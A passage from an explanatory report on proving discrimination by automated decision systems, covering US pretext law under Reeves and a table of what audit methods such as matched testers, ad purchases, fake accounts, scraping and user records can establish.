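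In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that if a jury disbelieves an employer's reason, it may, but doesn't have to, infer intentional discrimination from that disbelief and the claimant's initial case. This is the main difference from Europe, where the respondent loses if it can't disprove a presumption of discrimination. In the United States, the burden of persuasion stays with the claimant throughout.

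Software makes pretext harder to prove, because a recruiter who says an applicant lacked a certificate may be guessing why the program rejected him. Many American courts ask whether the employer honestly believed its reason, and a mistaken guess can be honest. The claimant's case is stronger if the employer gives conflicting reasons, or repeats its reason after seeing the test results.

### The strongest conclusion from each method

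The table shows the most that a well-designed study of each kind can usually establish without the company's internal records. With any of these methods, an investigator can get better evidence of what the company knew by reporting the findings to it and then repeating the study.

| Method | Effect | Cause | Knowledge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched testers and applications | Applicants with one trait got fewer offers or worse terms | The trait, or whatever signalled it, changed the answer | The company continued after it received the results | The company's stated reason is false, which allows a court to infer intent |
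| Purchased advertisements | One group saw an ad less often than another | The platform's delivery process caused the skew, though the model, rival bids and past clicks are hard to separate | The platform held audience figures that would have revealed the skew | Little, because optimisation for clicks can usually explain the result |
| Fake accounts | A user who appears vulnerable receives different treatment | The sign of vulnerability changed the output | The treatment continued after a warning | The system makes use of vulnerability, though perhaps nobody chose this |
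| Scraping | A harmful output is common among public outputs | Weak, unless a sudden change coincides with a new feature or safeguard | The output was so common and so public that the company could hardly have missed it | A false claim is built into the design, such as a timer that restarts |
| Records from real users | Identified people lost money, work or access | A change in the system came before the loss; stronger if volunteers follow randomly assigned instructions | Dated complaints and replies show when the company learned of the problem | The reason the company gave a user conflicts with the user's own records |
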